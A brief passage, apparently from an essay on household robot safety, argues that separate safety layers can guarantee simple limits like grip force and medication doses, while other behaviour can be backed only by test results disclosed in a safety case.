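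The argument for separation is very strong when a limit meets the four conditions, as grip force nearly does. It is much weaker for medicine, advice and omissions, where the layer would have to model almost as much as the planner does. The manufacturer of the household robot could reasonably guarantee the grip force and the doses the dispenser releases. For everything else the robot does, the manufacturer can offer only test results, and it should say so in the safety case.
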